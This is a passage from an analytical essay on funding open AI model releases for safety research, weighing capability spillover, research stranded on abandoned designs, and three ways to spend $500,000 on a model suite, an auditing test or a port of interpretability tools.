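A release that attracts researchers also attracts people who want to make AI more capable. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly may see this as the main drawback. This drawback exists even if nobody misuses the model.

Advocates of open models often count faster AI progress as a benefit, and Upadhyay and colleagues list it among the advantages of their proposal. They also report that the first Llama paper had about 15,800 citations, and that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies had used models derived from Llama to develop safety or interpretability tools. That is about one such study for every 260 citations. The ratio is crude, because many papers cite Llama without using it and 60 is a minimum, but it suggests that safety research is a small part of the work a popular release supports.

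EleutherAI replied that the GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage and that others would build such models anyway, so an open copy would speed up progress only a little.

The argument is strongest for a model that repeats what companies can already do. Even then, releasing a working model has a different effect from publishing the method, since thousands of people who could never afford to train GPT-3 can experiment on a copy. EleutherAI's claim that others would soon release such models also weakens its case for releasing one, because if that was true, safety researchers would soon have had one anyway. Pythia's checkpoints are easier to defend because they were unusually useful for studying training and did not exceed the best existing performance.

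*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) gives a more general answer. Because understanding how a model works can suggest ways to improve it, the paper recommends comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capability, and showing the riskiest results to a few trusted people first. A group could apply the same rule to each part of a release, and publish its analysis tools and checkpoints while holding back a training method that makes models much cheaper.

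This kind of spillover happened when work meant to explain transformers helped researchers design a competitor. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state-space models did worse than transformers at language. One of their tests came from interpretability research on attention heads that continue repeated patterns. State-space models did badly on it, so the researchers designed a new layer to fix the weakness. Dao later created Mamba, also a state-space model, with Gu. Nobody can say how much later Mamba would have appeared without that test.

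It is hard to spread a favoured design without also speeding up AI progress. Nvidia and Alibaba adopted running-state layers because they saved memory and performed well. A design that is both safer and more efficient would have the best chance of spreading the same way, but it would also let developers train or run more capable systems on the same budget. The weight-sparse models mostly avoid this problem because they are so inefficient, but that also makes developers unlikely to adopt them.

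There is moderate evidence that open releases increase research, but only weak evidence that they speed up the most capable systems. Habibi's estimate suggests that Llama made language-model researchers more active, but much of that activity may have had no effect on leading companies. Measuring that effect would require tracing which outside results the companies used, which they rarely disclose.

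### Stranded work

Research is stranded when it concerns a design that nobody later builds. The people who use a release bear most of this cost. Suppose ten research groups each assign two people to a favoured design for a year, at $150,000 a person. They spend $3 million, about six times the price of training both copies of Pythia. If developers never adopt the design and 40% of the work is useful elsewhere, the groups lose $1.8 million. These figures are illustrative, but researchers' time could easily cost more than the release they study.

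Some products of the research would keep more of their value than others.

| Product | Its use if developers never adopt the design |
|---|---|
| Training data in a known order | Training any other language model |
| A transformer trained to match the design | Ordinary research on transformers |
| Tests of a model's behaviour | Testing almost any model |
| General methods of analysis | Often reusable after some changes |
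| Software adapters for the design | Repeating old experiments |
| Autoencoders, circuits and steering directions | Mainly as examples of what is possible |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work on weight-sparse models falls in the middle of this table. Their method for testing short descriptions of single weights also runs on Pythia, so other people can use it even if sparse models don't prove useful. The descriptions apply only to the models they studied, unless Gao and colleagues' plan to translate between sparse and dense models works.

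Research on a design can also stay useful when companies adopt only part of it. Nvidia and Alibaba never switched to pure running-state models, but a method for reading Mamba's state might still help someone study the running-state layers in a Nemotron model. Work on popular designs can lose its value too. Autoencoders trained on Llama do not fit Qwen, and the gains from random rewards on Qwen often failed to appear on other models. The lost work should be compared with the research people would otherwise have done, some of which would also have gone out of date.

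Researchers can see this risk in advance. A doctoral student who doubts that anyone will build state-space models has good reason to study transformers instead. In that case the makers lose the money they spent on the release, but other people waste very little time on it. The makers could help by stating what they expect developers to adopt and what would change their minds, so that people can decide whether the design is worth a year of work.

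Hardly any direct evidence shows how large this loss is. The case histories show that designs fail and that parts of them survive, but nobody seems to have measured how much research on an abandoned design proves useful later. One could estimate this by taking papers on a design that lost favour around 2020, such as capsule networks, and counting how many later papers on other designs use their methods rather than just cite them.

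### Three ways to spend $500,000

A group with $500,000 might favour a design in which most layers keep a running state. It could train a suite of models, build a test of how easily people can find hidden behaviour in any model, or port the usual analysis tools to existing models of this kind. The comparison assumes $2 per GPU-hour and $200,000 a year for an engineer.

The suite would have models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia was. Judging by the training speeds in *LinMix* and the Deep Ignorance project, three ordinary transformers of these sizes would take about 15,600 GPU-hours. In *LinMix*, a small model with mixed layers like those in Qwen3.5 took 17% longer to train than a transformer, so three mixed-layer models of the same sizes would take about 18,200. The six final runs would cost $68,000 together, but the total would be about $214,000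 if experiments used the same share of computing as they did in Olmo 3's pretraining.

| | Model suite | Auditing test | Port of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | $214,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Engineers | $236,000 | $300,000 | $310,000 |
| Pay for auditors | – | $60,000 | – |
| Upkeep | $50,000 (one year) | $100,000 (two years) | $100,000 (two years) |

The $90,000 for the port would pay for training autoencoders. Computing for the first Gemma Scope would have cost at least about that much. The other amounts are guesses that fit the budget. Changes in GPU prices would affect the suite most. At $2.74 an hour, its computing would cost $293,000, leaving enough for about nine months of engineering instead of 14.

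The port would probably gain more users than the suite, because the suite would leave researchers to write most of their own software. But the suite would let them compare each model with a transformer trained on the same text, which is mostly impossible with the existing models. All three projects carry little risk of misuse, since none would produce a model close in capability to the best open ones.

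The auditing test would do the least to promote the design, but almost none of the work would be stranded, because the test would also work on transformers. It could also show whether the design is worth promoting. If auditors found hidden behaviour no faster in running-state models than in transformers, the group would have little reason to spend another $500,000 on a port, and ten research groups could avoid spending $3 million worth of their time on the design.

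For a running-state design, which already has public models, it is therefore best to pay for the test first, and then for the port if the result is good. A group whose design exists only on paper would have to train a model before anyone could test the design. It could leave out the suite's 7-billion-parameter models, which account for more than half the suite's computing, and spend the $118,000 saved on about seven months of porting. This would not work for weight-sparse transformers, because at 100 times the usual computing, a single sparse model equal to the smallest transformer in the suite would take about $437,000 of the budget.
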